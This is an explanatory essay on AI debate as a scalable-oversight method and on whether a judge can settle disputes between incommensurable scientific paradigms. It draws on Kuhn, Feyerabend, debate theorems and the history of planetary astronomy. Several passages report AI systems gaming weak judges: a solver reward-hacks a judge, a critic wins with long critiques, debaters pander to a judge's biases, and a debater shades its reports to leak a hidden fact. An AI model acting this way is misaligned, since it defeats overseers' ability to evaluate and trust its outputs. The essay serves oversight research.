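# Can AI debate settle disputes between incommensurable paradigms?

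## How AI debate works and what incommensurable paradigms are

AI debate is a proposed method for scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable system. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which wins. The method depends on the judge being able to tell, by the end, which side has the better case. It is an open question whether a judge can do that when the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about a very similar difficulty, which they call incommensurability.

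Suppose a museum wants to know whether a portrait is by a certain seventeenth-century painter. One AI system argues that it is, because specialists who have studied his work for decades recognise his hand in it. The other argues that it isn't, because the ground layer contains a mixture of pigments found in none of his documented works. The first replies that painters used whatever pigments their suppliers had, so pigments cannot overrule the specialists' judgement. The second replies that a judgement nobody can check is not evidence. The judge, a trustee with no background in art history or chemistry, can confirm that the specialists do recognise the hand and that the laboratory did find the pigments. These facts don't settle the dispute, because both systems accept them and disagree about what they prove.

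### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the simplest version as a game between two agents, Alice and Bob. Both see the same question and each states an answer, though the answers may be identical. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

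Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, without trying to list every consideration. An agent that changes its answer partway through should lose. If Alice switches to Hawaii, for example, she should lose because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments as a tree, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both agents are strong and choose their best move at every turn, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two professional Go players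 gives even an amateur some idea of which player is better.

The method's usefulness depends on the paper's central claim that in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Where the claim holds, both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because an opponent can exploit a false statement. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Their evidence was a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, along with some results from complexity theory about what a limited judge could decide under ideal play. The judge in the experiment was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying one each declared a digit and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest agent won 88.9% of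 the time. That is a large gain, but the rules made it impossible to lie about a pixel, and neither agent could dispute whether pixels were the right thing to look at, whereas the museum's trustee could face both problems.

Debate is used to provide a training signal for AI systems. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate good behaviour for the system to imitate. For others, a person can't do the task but can recognise a good result; Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Harder tasks produce outputs with flaws too subtle for a person to spot unaided. A second system could point out these flaws, but its criticism may also contain a mistake, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and continuing this exchange leads to a debate. After training, the system can answer questions without debating, but it keeps what the judge's verdicts taught it. If the judge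 regularly rewarded the wrong kind of argument, the system will have learned to produce that kind.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this on a large language model and competition-style mathematics problems. One model learned to play both a solver and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout. Without the critic, the solver learned to write incorrect solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without. Accuracy also held up after the peak instead of falling away, which matters more than the two-point difference because nobody can choose the best moment to stop training on a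 task that has no known answers. The critic needed a word limit, because in early runs without one it won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured.

Results from experiments that use debate without training on it are more mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions make sense for mathematics, where solver, critic and judge all accept the same test of a right answer. In the museum example, it is unclear what "better" would mean, because the specialist and the chemist would judge each other's work by different standards.

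### Incommensurability

The term "incommensurable" comes from geometry, where it means having no common measure. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the term to scientific theories in separate publications.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn uses "paradigm" to mean a body of theory, methods, exemplary problems and standards that a research community works within. On his account, most science takes place within a paradigm, until anomalies build up and a rival replaces it. During the change, supporters of the old and new paradigms partly talk past each other. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, attributes this to three kinds of difference that Kuhn at first did not distinguish.

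In one form of incommensurability, rival paradigms have different standards for which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as a solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives Kuhn's example of Newton's theory, which met wide resistance at first because it did not explain the attractive forces between bodies, as followers of Aristotle and Descartes required of any mechanics. Once Newton's theory was accepted, physicists stopped treating the question of what explains these forces as legitimate until general relativity offered an answer.

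In such cases, the two sides differ partly in their evidential standards, which are stated or tacit rules for what counts as evidence and how much weight it has. Most of these rules go unnoticed. Fogelin (2005, first published in 1985) gives the example of baseball record books in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*. Two fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, and if someone objected to relying on record books in general, the fans would find the objection too bizarre to answer. People can show that a record book contains mistakes, but only by relying on other things that everyone in the conversation accepts.

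Meanings also change between paradigms. Scientific terms depend on one another and on the theory around them, so a word that stays in use after a scientific revolution may have a different meaning. For example, a body has a single mass in Newton's mechanics, while relativity theory distinguishes its rest mass from its relativistic mass. Philosophers call this meaning variance, and they dispute how serious a problem it is, since two scientists can mean different things by a word and still be talking about the same thing.

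Kuhn's remaining claim was that training in a paradigm shapes what a scientist sees, so that a Newtonian sees a pendulum where an Aristotelian saw a weight in constrained fall. He wrote that proponents of competing paradigms "practice their trades in different worlds", but admitted that he could not explain exactly in what sense. The museum's dispute is mostly about standards, but it could easily come to involve differences in meaning and perception too. One side may take "by the painter" to mean painted by his own hand, while the other takes it to include work from his workshop, and a specialist may see hesitation in a brushstroke that the chemist does not see.

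Feyerabend's version, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, was narrower. He confined incommensurability to differences of meaning between very general theories that specify what kinds of things exist. Two such theories are incommensurable when no statement of one follows from the other or contradicts it, because their words mean different things. For example, "the ball fell down" means on an Aristotelian theory that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, and on Newton's that gravity pulled it towards the centre of the Earth, so two physicists could both accept the sentence and still agree on very little. Kuhn later moved closer to this position and came to treat the choice of standards as a separate matter. Commentators now call the problem with concepts taxonomic incommensurability and the problem with standards methodological incommensurability. The methodological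 kind threatens AI debate more directly, because a judge can ask a debater to define a term but must already have a standard to decide who has won.

Incommensurable theories can still be compared, just as a square's diagonal is plainly longer than its side even though the two lengths are incommensurable. Kuhn and Feyerabend both spent years rejecting the claim that such theories cannot be compared. Kuhn held that scientists compare theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that these work as values that guide a choice without dictating it. Two reasonable people can weigh them differently and choose different theories. Feyerabend gave Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a fluid, as an example of a decisive test between incommensurable theories. The motion was familiar long before anyone thought it counted against classical thermodynamics.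 Then Einstein used the rival kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, to predict the random character of the jitter, and Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction. Classical thermodynamics had no way to explain it. Physicists could see which theory had done better without a neutral description of the observation.

Sankey gives a harsher reading, defining incommensurability as "incomparability, or limited comparability", and takes the early Kuhn to hold that purely rational means cannot end a debate between paradigms. The 1962 texts offer some support for this, since Feyerabend wrote in his paper that incommensurable theories "may not possess any comparable consequences, observational or otherwise". But the same paper contains the Brownian motion example, so he can't have meant that evidence is unable to favour one theory over another. Kuhn and Feyerabend both ruled out a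 point-by-point comparison with the force of a proof. That is still awkward for AI debate, which works by narrowing a dispute to one point.

Incommensurability is easy to confuse with underdetermination, where the available evidence does not fix which theory to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the textbook example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. People facing underdetermination can still agree completely on what would settle the question, such as looking in the shopping bag.

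A deep disagreement is one that extends to the background beliefs and procedures people normally use to resolve disagreements, as if one of the baseball fans really did reject record books. Fogelin, who coined the term, held that argument cannot settle such disputes. Philosophers don't agree on what makes them deep. According to Arroyo's *What are Deep Disagreements?* (2024), some point to single beliefs that no reason could support or refute, and others to whole systems of belief whose adherents cannot offer each other acceptable reasons. The museum's dispute looks deep in the second way, because another pigment sample would not persuade the party who thinks pigments are irrelevant.

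### Where a clash can enter an AI debate

Assigning debaters positions to defend could introduce a clash of paradigms. This need not happen in the original game, because the agents choose their own answers and neither has to argue for something false. Many experiments assign the answers instead. If an experimenter gives one debater the specialist's conclusion and the other the chemist's, this more or less forces each to argue from the standards that favour its side, whatever it would otherwise accept.

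A clash between paradigms in an AI debate may be partly an artefact of how the debate is set up. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters and assigned them opposing statements about scientific and technological developments. They also required each debater to keep its arguments consistent with a broader stance. For example, one debater might have to argue throughout as though supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The team worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position and just word it differently. So a debate can look like a meeting of two schools of thought when one model wrote both sides. Because the reward is zero-sum, a debater that is losing by a shared standard also has an incentive to dispute the standard,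 and a judge would have trouble telling this tactic from a principled objection.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) includes a rule of "framework neutrality" in its prompt for AI judges. If both sides offer valid but competing frameworks for evaluating the debate, the judge should stay neutral between them. This is sensible where the arguments can be weighed within either framework. It would not help the museum's trustee decide, because choosing a framework in that case nearly determines the winner.

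The debaters might also differ because developers trained them differently. A model trained mainly on connoisseurs' catalogues could argue against one trained mainly on laboratory reports, and each would apply its own standards unprompted. General-purpose models seem to be much less varied than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and found that their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, but the paper also suggests the more general explanation that all three models learned from much the same internet text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models and found that those from the same company, or with the same architecture, were more likely to agree with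 each other when both were wrong. It also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

These are studies of mistakes, and models can make the same mistake without holding the same evidential standard, just as two pundits can both predict an election wrongly for unrelated reasons. The models studied are also now well behind the best ones. Still, shared training text is a plausible source of shared standards, and nothing in the trend suggests that newer models have become less alike.

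The point is stronger in self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself. Irving and colleagues recommend running both agents on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, because a debate is only fair if the agents are about equally strong. Kenton and colleagues did the same. Two copies of one model probably share standards too, even if their prompts make them argue as though they don't. If they share standards, a clash caused by different training is mostly ruled out, and any serious difference in standards has to come from the assigned positions or from the judge.

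The judge is the more worrying source. Irving and colleagues noticed that Bob's case may depend on premises that he and Alice both accept but the human does not. Suppose both copies of the model regard the pigments as conclusive, but the trustee judging the debate trusts only visual inspection. The debater who argues from the pigments loses, even though everyone who understands the question would think that case better. Over many debates, such losses would train the model to argue from brushwork. Some evidence suggests that models already adjust to their audience without such training. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions with no correct answer and gave the debaters a description of the judge, in one case a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge.

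A debater could try to change the judge's standard instead of pandering to it. Irving and colleagues discuss cases where a debater must persuade the judge that an unfamiliar form of reasoning is sound before relying on it, and they concede that this may be impossible. More recent plans for debate note the problem but don't solve it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists "good human input" among the conditions debate needs to work.

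The original rules include one provision for answers that are hard to compare. Alice may argue that the holiday question has no confident answer because Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar, and the judge should reward her if the argument holds up. To defeat it, Bob must name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, including those the judge finds hard to compare. The judge cannot accept every such argument, because debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance always wins. Irving and colleagues expected people to notice if agents pleaded ignorance too often. They were less sure anyone would notice if Alice should have done so but didn't, and Bob could not win by pointing this out.

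## Debate over a long computation: what the proofs assume about the judge

The mathematical case for debate starts from questions on which nobody disputes the standard of evidence. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. A computer can quickly check whether a single number is prime, even a large one, but counting the primes among all numbers of up to a hundred binary digits this way would mean checking about 10³⁰ numbers.

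A small example shows how debate avoids this problem. Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The two figures must add up to seven, so if the total is false, at least one of them is false. Bob picks 9 to 16. Alice says this range has one prime up to 12 and two after it, and Bob picks 13 to 16. Alice puts one prime in 13–14 and the other in 15–16, and Bob picks 15–16. Alice then has to name the prime, and she says 15. The judge checks that 15 is divisible by 3, so Bob wins.

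The judge has done some addition and checked one number. Doubling the range would add only one split, so a debate about all 10³⁰ numbers takes about a hundred splits. If Alice had told the truth throughout, every figure Bob could pick would have been correct, so he could not have won.

Irving and colleagues generalise this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The computer's running time is unlimited, so PSPACE includes problems that no real machine could finish, such as finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. According to their theorem, for every problem in PSPACE, some judge running in polynomial time gets the right answer if the debaters play perfectly.

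The proof is short because PSPACE problems already have the shape of a game. The answer to such a problem is yes exactly when a statement of this form is true:

*There is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that for every x₄ … H(question, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) = yes.*

Here H is a check that a computer can run quickly. Alice chooses the odd-numbered x's and tries to make H return yes, while Bob chooses the even-numbered ones and tries to make it return no. With best play, Alice wins if the statement is true and Bob wins if it is false. The judge only has to run H at the end. A judge who hears from Alice alone can settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and each further turn by a debater extends the range of problems the judge can settle.

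The judge may need to read only a small part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time*, a 2026 paper, proves that for any question that debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

These results assume that Bob knows which of Alice's figures is false. In the prime-counting debate, he could know this only by doing the enormous count himself. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy for this reason, and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The results also assume that H is an algorithm, which excludes a judge's opinion.

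### Human judgement as an oracle

Nobody can write down an algorithm for deciding whether a study is well designed. Later models therefore let the computation consult an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step without revealing how it got the answer. Here the oracle stands for human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a weak checker can verify very long computations for precisely specified tasks by questioning one untrusted machine, but that the best-known theorems showing this fail once the computation consults a black box. Having two machines compete avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for ways to use only one machine, because debate assumes two equally able debaters, one of them truthful, and that may be unrealistic.

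In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win with little more work than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. The guarantee covers only reasoning in which people could check every step, given enough time.

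Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell Alice to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which people can disagree about. Alice estimates that three-quarters of human raters would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the question goes to raters, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters. Otherwise Bob wins. The debaters are therefore arguing about what the raters will say. When answers vary from rater to rater, the proof also requires that the final result not be too sensitive to them. If the probability of each oracle answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K.

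Writing everything out loses the main advantage of the prime-counting debate, which is that most of the argument never has to appear. But letting Alice split her claim into parts can fail when neither debater knows where the mistake is. Suppose she claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because finding the factors would take far too long. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

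*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem by changing Bob's job. Bob gives a probability for each part of Alice's argument, and she has to pick a part and say whether his figure is too high or too low. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, Bob can spread a little doubt over all the parts, and she cannot show that any one figure is far off. Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average winnings across questions, using computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument whose parts she can answer. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. The authors corrected this definition in July 2026 after finding an error in the main theorem.

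*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee so that it holds for every question, not just on average. It also makes honesty the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the 99 papers on it are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim fails, at least 17 of those 66 must be unsound or unsupportive, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one by picking at random, even if he doesn't know which they are. If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, a single mistake would overturn the majority. Bob can point this out, and she loses because her argument is too fragile.

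The same procedure can continue inside each paper. With three levels, a full check would cover nearly a million questions. In a single debate, though, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 300 repetitions would catch it 99% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. The result also depends on the majority rule, because their model needs a rule for combining the parts, and it must be one that "all parties agree on" at the start. In a dispute between paradigms, the parties may not agree on one.

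### Two debaters with different oracles

In these models Alice, Bob and the judge all consult the same oracle. The museum's portrait can show what happens when they don't. Suppose both debaters accept the rule that the attribution stands if the answer to all four questions below is yes. For simplicity, Bob now grants that the specialists' judgement is evidence and disagrees with Alice only about the pigments.

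| Question | Alice's own answer | Bob's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the specialists recognise the painter's hand? | Yes | Yes |
| Does their recognition support the attribution? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the panel old enough? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the attribution compatible with a pigment mixture found in none of his documented works? | Yes | No |

The first two questions form the branch of the argument about the evidence for the painter, and the other two form the branch about whether anything rules him out. Alice defends the attribution. Bob picks the second branch, then the question about pigments, and the trustee answers it. Alice wins if the trustee says yes, and Bob wins if the trustee says no. The debaters' own answers don't affect the result.

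A well-trained debater's own views don't affect what it would argue, either. Suppose Bob considers the pigments conclusive but expects, with 80% confidence, that the trustee will not. If he is free to choose his answer, he does better by defending the attribution. Likewise, if Alice considered the pigments inconclusive but expected the trustee to trust the laboratory, she would do better by disputing the attribution. So the debaters need to predict the judge's standard, but they don't need to share it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret their model in the same way, with the AI predicting what a person would answer when a debater consults the oracle, and only the judge's questions going to actual people.

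This is good for debate in one respect, because two systems trained in rival paradigms can have a debate with a well-defined winner, provided that both understand the judge. They may also save the judge some searching, since in a clash like this one Bob knows exactly which question divides them. But "correct" has a very limited meaning in the theorems. The correct answer is whatever the full computation would produce if the oracle answered every question in it. It is therefore that the painter made the portrait if the trustee says yes about the pigments, and that he didn't if the trustee says no. Li and colleagues use pairs of oracles like these to prove how many questions a checker needs to ask. The two oracles agree on most questions but give opposite overall answers, and a checker can't tell them apart without asking about a point where they differ.

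Bob could object to the rule for combining the answers by saying that the first two questions are irrelevant if the pigments are wrong. The debaters could make this objection another question for the trustee. That solves the formal problem, but the trustee would then supply both the significance of the facts and the rule for weighing them, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

A panel of judges drawn from both schools does not fix this. If half the raters accept the attribution despite the pigments, the full computation returns yes half the time. The theorem for variable judgements covers only questions on which the computation returns yes more than two-thirds of the time or less than one-third. If the debaters are asked to estimate how the raters split, the protocol can still establish that the split is even, but it gives no guarantee about the attribution.

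The models also treat the oracle as fixed. A trustee who came to trust pigment analysis halfway through a debate would, mathematically, be a different oracle by the end. But people change their minds, and Carro and colleagues found that human judges corrected their judgements through debate while weaker AI judges did not. The proofs do not cover whether such a change counts as learning or as manipulation.

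### Worries from the original paper

Irving and colleagues anticipated several of these difficulties in 2018. One was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems right, which makes it harder for Bob to win with premises that the judge rejects. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges or changing their instructions. These remedies make sense when judges depart from a standard they would endorse on reflection, but they do much less to change a standard the judges do endorse. A majority vote among connoisseurs will mostly remove individual mistakes and leave connoisseurship in place, and choosing the better judges requires some agreement on what good judgement is.

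Another worry was that the judge might not understand the debate. Suppose the question is whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct, and Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. The debaters narrow this down to a single inference about mathematical objects the judge has never heard of. The judge may still be able to check it. Someone who doesn't know what a "left adjoint" is can see that if left adjoints are unique, and a certain thing is the left adjoint of something unique, then that thing is unique too. An unfamiliar way of reasoning is a harder problem than unfamiliar words. Irving and colleagues give the example of combining evidence by probability, which may only work if the judge understands probabilistic reasoning, and they suppose that advanced systems could rely on methods that no human yet knows. The theorem doesn't show how to convince a judge that such a method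 is sound, because the judge's acceptance of a method is part of the oracle.

They were also unsure how debate would handle evidence that has to be combined. A debate follows one line of argument, but a judgement may rest on twenty weak clues. One debater can state a summary of the evidence and let the other attack any part of it, as in the prime-counting debate. This works well when the clues combine by something like addition, but less well when they overlap. Suppose ten specialists recognise the painter's hand, and all ten learned to do so from the same teacher. Bob could attack each opinion and find nothing wrong with it, because the weakness is that the opinions aren't independent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues say in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that existing protocols such as debate still have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence. This matters particularly for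 disputes between paradigms, because a paradigm gives its members shared training and assumptions, so their judgements will tend to overlap.

Debaters who face a question like this could plead ignorance, as Alice could over Bali and Alaska. Irving and colleagues show how such a plea might work in a formal game. Suppose a debate can last only 100 moves, and Alice claims that the game is too long to settle in that time. She then plays to delay while Bob plays to win quickly. Her plea succeeds unless he wins within 100 moves.

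That test works because both players can count to 100, but there is no equivalent test for incomparability. The trustee must also decide whether brushwork and pigments are too dissimilar to weigh against each other, and a trustee with a firm standard will see no difficulty in weighing them. A plea of incomparability is most likely to succeed before a judge who already has doubts. A judge who confidently applies one paradigm to another's evidence most needs to hear the plea but is least likely to reward it.

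### A judge who is sometimes wrong

All this assumes that the judge's answers are right, or at least the ones we want. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, weakens this assumption. He supposes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from a known distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. In his protocol, Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob tries to defeat her. Bob may mark any questions as unreliable, up to a fraction ε of the distribution. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he chooses. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

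Bob can't list every question he wants to mark, because there are too many. Irving solves this by freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a particular question, and Cliff forgets each question before the next. Sampling questions from the distribution shows whether he is rejecting too many.

The protocol can still be useful against a paradigm, whose errors come in clusters, because it assumes only that errors are few, not that they are scattered. Suppose that one in every two hundred of the museum's questions is about unusual pigments, and that the trustee may be wrong about all of those. If ε is 1%, Bob can mark all of them. In the debate above, he would then overrule the trustee on pigments and defeat Alice's case for the attribution. If Alice instead argued from the pigments that the painter did not make the portrait, Bob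 would overrule the trustee in the other direction and defeat that case too, so neither claim could be proved from the pigments. This outcome is reasonable, and quite close to the admission of ignorance that was hard to obtain under the 2018 rules. An argument that avoided pigments, perhaps one based on a signed receipt, could still win.

Paradigms are seldom so small. A trustee who trusts only visual inspection might be wrong about pigments, X-rays, canvas weaves and the dating of panels, which could easily make up a tenth of the questions. With ε at 1%, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds. Raising ε to 10% restores it, but then Bob can overrule so many answers that hardly any argument can succeed. Choosing ε is also hard. In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure it when many questions have no source of correct answers to check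 the judge's against. Irving replied that larger teams of better experts with more time could sometimes supply more accurate answers. Failing that, developers could raise ε until it began to interfere with useful work, then lower it a little. Larger teams would help with careless mistakes, but if the museum recruited them all from the same school as the trustee, they would agree with the trustee about pigments and the measured error rate would be misleadingly low.

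Irving himself points out a further difficulty with the choice of distribution, which is that a judge may be right about nearly all the questions people normally ask but wrong about the strange ones that trained debaters steer towards. Debaters from rival paradigms have a reason to steer towards the questions on which the paradigms differ, since those decide the winner. Questions about pigments might make up one in two hundred of the museum's ordinary questions but nearly all of those that reach the trustee in debates. The trustee's error rate on ordinary questions would then be a poor guide to the accuracy of the verdicts.

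*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies how a fallible person can check a single model's answer. Its guarantees assume limits on how often each check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Those limits are plausible when mistakes come from lapses of attention, but a person whose paradigm gives the wrong answer to a certain kind of question will get it wrong every time, so repeating the check won't help.

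### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even a judge with a sound standard controls only the verdict, not which arguments the debaters use to reach it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win with any of several honest arguments, and may choose between them for reasons unrelated to the question. For example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe could select evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause, although the judge is only deciding whether the bridge is safe.

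To measure the effect, Holland and colleagues take the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step. The judge has to allow some error in these reports, and Alice uses this allowance to shift all of them slightly up or slightly down, depending on some hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, her chance of winning hardly changes, but over many steps the debate still reveals more and more about the hidden fact. If Alice halves the shifts, the debate has to run about four times as long to reveal as much.

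They propose letting Bob complain about a consistent bias across many reports, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. With this check, an honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time in a debate where Alice is right, while a debater who shades her reports beyond the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. The check requires more work from the judge and addresses only this kind of shading, so it does not stop a debater from choosing between two sound arguments.

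That choice could matter a great deal where paradigms compete. Suppose many of the museum's attributions could be proved equally well from brushwork or from documents, and a debater always argues from brushwork. Even if every verdict were correct, the trustee would come to think that brushwork is the evidence that matters. Because the trustee's standard is the oracle for the next debate, a run of correct verdicts could change which verdicts are correct later.

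## Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho: shared criteria weighed differently

A dispute can be hard to judge even when both sides accept the same standards. European astronomers around 1600 agreed on the recorded positions of the planets, and largely on what makes a theory good, yet competent astronomers chose differently among the systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho. Sankey's *Incommensurability and Theory Change* describes a different kind of stand-off, in which the two sides share no standards and each defends its theory by its own.

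### Three systems, one set of planetary positions

Seen from the Earth, the stars keep a fixed pattern that turns overhead once a day. The five planets visible without a telescope drift slowly through this pattern, usually eastward. Now and then a planet slows down, moves backwards for some weeks or months, and then resumes its eastward drift. An astronomer's main job was to predict where each planet would be on a given night, including during these reversals.

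Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, placed a motionless Earth at the centre. In his system, each planet moves round a small circle, whose own centre moves round a large circle about the Earth. The planet appears to go backwards while it is on the inner part of the small circle. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a rival system that put the Sun at the centre and made the Earth a planet that spins once a day and circles the Sun once a year. On his account, Mars only seems to reverse when the Earth overtakes it, much as a slower car seems to slide backwards when you pass it. Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer with the best instruments of his day, published a compromise in 1588. His Earth stays still, the Sun and Moon go round it, and the planets go round the Sun.

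This example shows why Tycho's and Copernicus's systems can predict the same planetary positions. Suppose the distance from the Earth to the Sun is one unit, and (x, y) means x units to the right and y units up. In Copernicus's system the Sun is at (0, 0). If the Earth is at (1, 0) and Mars is at (0, 1.5) on some night, an astronomer on the Earth sees Mars along the arrow (0, 1.5) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1.5). In Tycho's system the Earth is at (0, 0). The Sun must be at (−1, 0), because that is where people on the Earth see it, and Mars is still 1.5 units above the Sun. Mars is therefore at (−1, 0) + (0, 1.5) = (−1, 1.5), in the same direction and at the same distance from the Earth as before.

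More generally, let E be the arrow from the Sun to the Earth and M the arrow from the Sun to Mars. Seen from the Earth, Mars is at M − E in Copernicus's system and at −E + M in Tycho's. These are always equal, whatever the shape of the orbits. When Johannes Kepler later replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses, a follower of Tycho could have copied the ellipses and matched Kepler's predictions exactly.

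For Mars, Ptolemy's system adds roughly the same arrows in the other order, with M as the large circle and −E as the small one. The observations fix only the direction of the total. Doubling both arrows changes the total to (−2, 3), which points the same way, so Ptolemy had to set the size of each planet's circles separately. In the other two systems, the same E appears in every planet's sum, which fixes the relative sizes of all the orbits.

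Copernicus's and Tycho's systems give different predictions for the stars. If a star is at R, measured from the Sun, then Copernicus's astronomer sees it at R − E. Because E goes round once a year, the star should appear to shift slightly back and forth, an effect called stellar parallax. In Tycho's system the stars are centred on a motionless Earth, so they should not shift. Tycho could measure angles to about a sixtieth of a degree, and he found no parallax. Copernicans answered that the stars must be too far away for anyone to see the parallax.

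They were right, but the evidence came much later. In the late 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley was looking for parallax and found a different yearly shift, now called the aberration of starlight. Someone walking through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forwards, and an astronomer on a moving Earth has to tilt a telescope in the same way. The Earth moves at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the tilt is about 1/180 of a degree, and its direction changes over the year. Friedrich Bessel finally measured a star's parallax in 1838, and it was about a ten-thousandth of a degree, well over a hundred times too small for Tycho to have seen.

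### Equivalence that lapses

Until Bradley, astronomers could not decide between Tycho and Copernicus from observations of position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of situation contrastive underdetermination, where the evidence for one theory supports a rival equally well. It is transient if the evidence so far leaves the choice open, and permanent if all possible evidence would. Some philosophers have argued that every theory has rivals with exactly the same observable consequences, which would make the permanent kind very common.

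Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that two theories are equivalent only relative to what people know at the time. They argued that what people can observe depends on their instruments and their other knowledge. A theory also predicts very little without further assumptions, and scientists revise those assumptions. Two theories with the same observable consequences today may therefore have different ones later.

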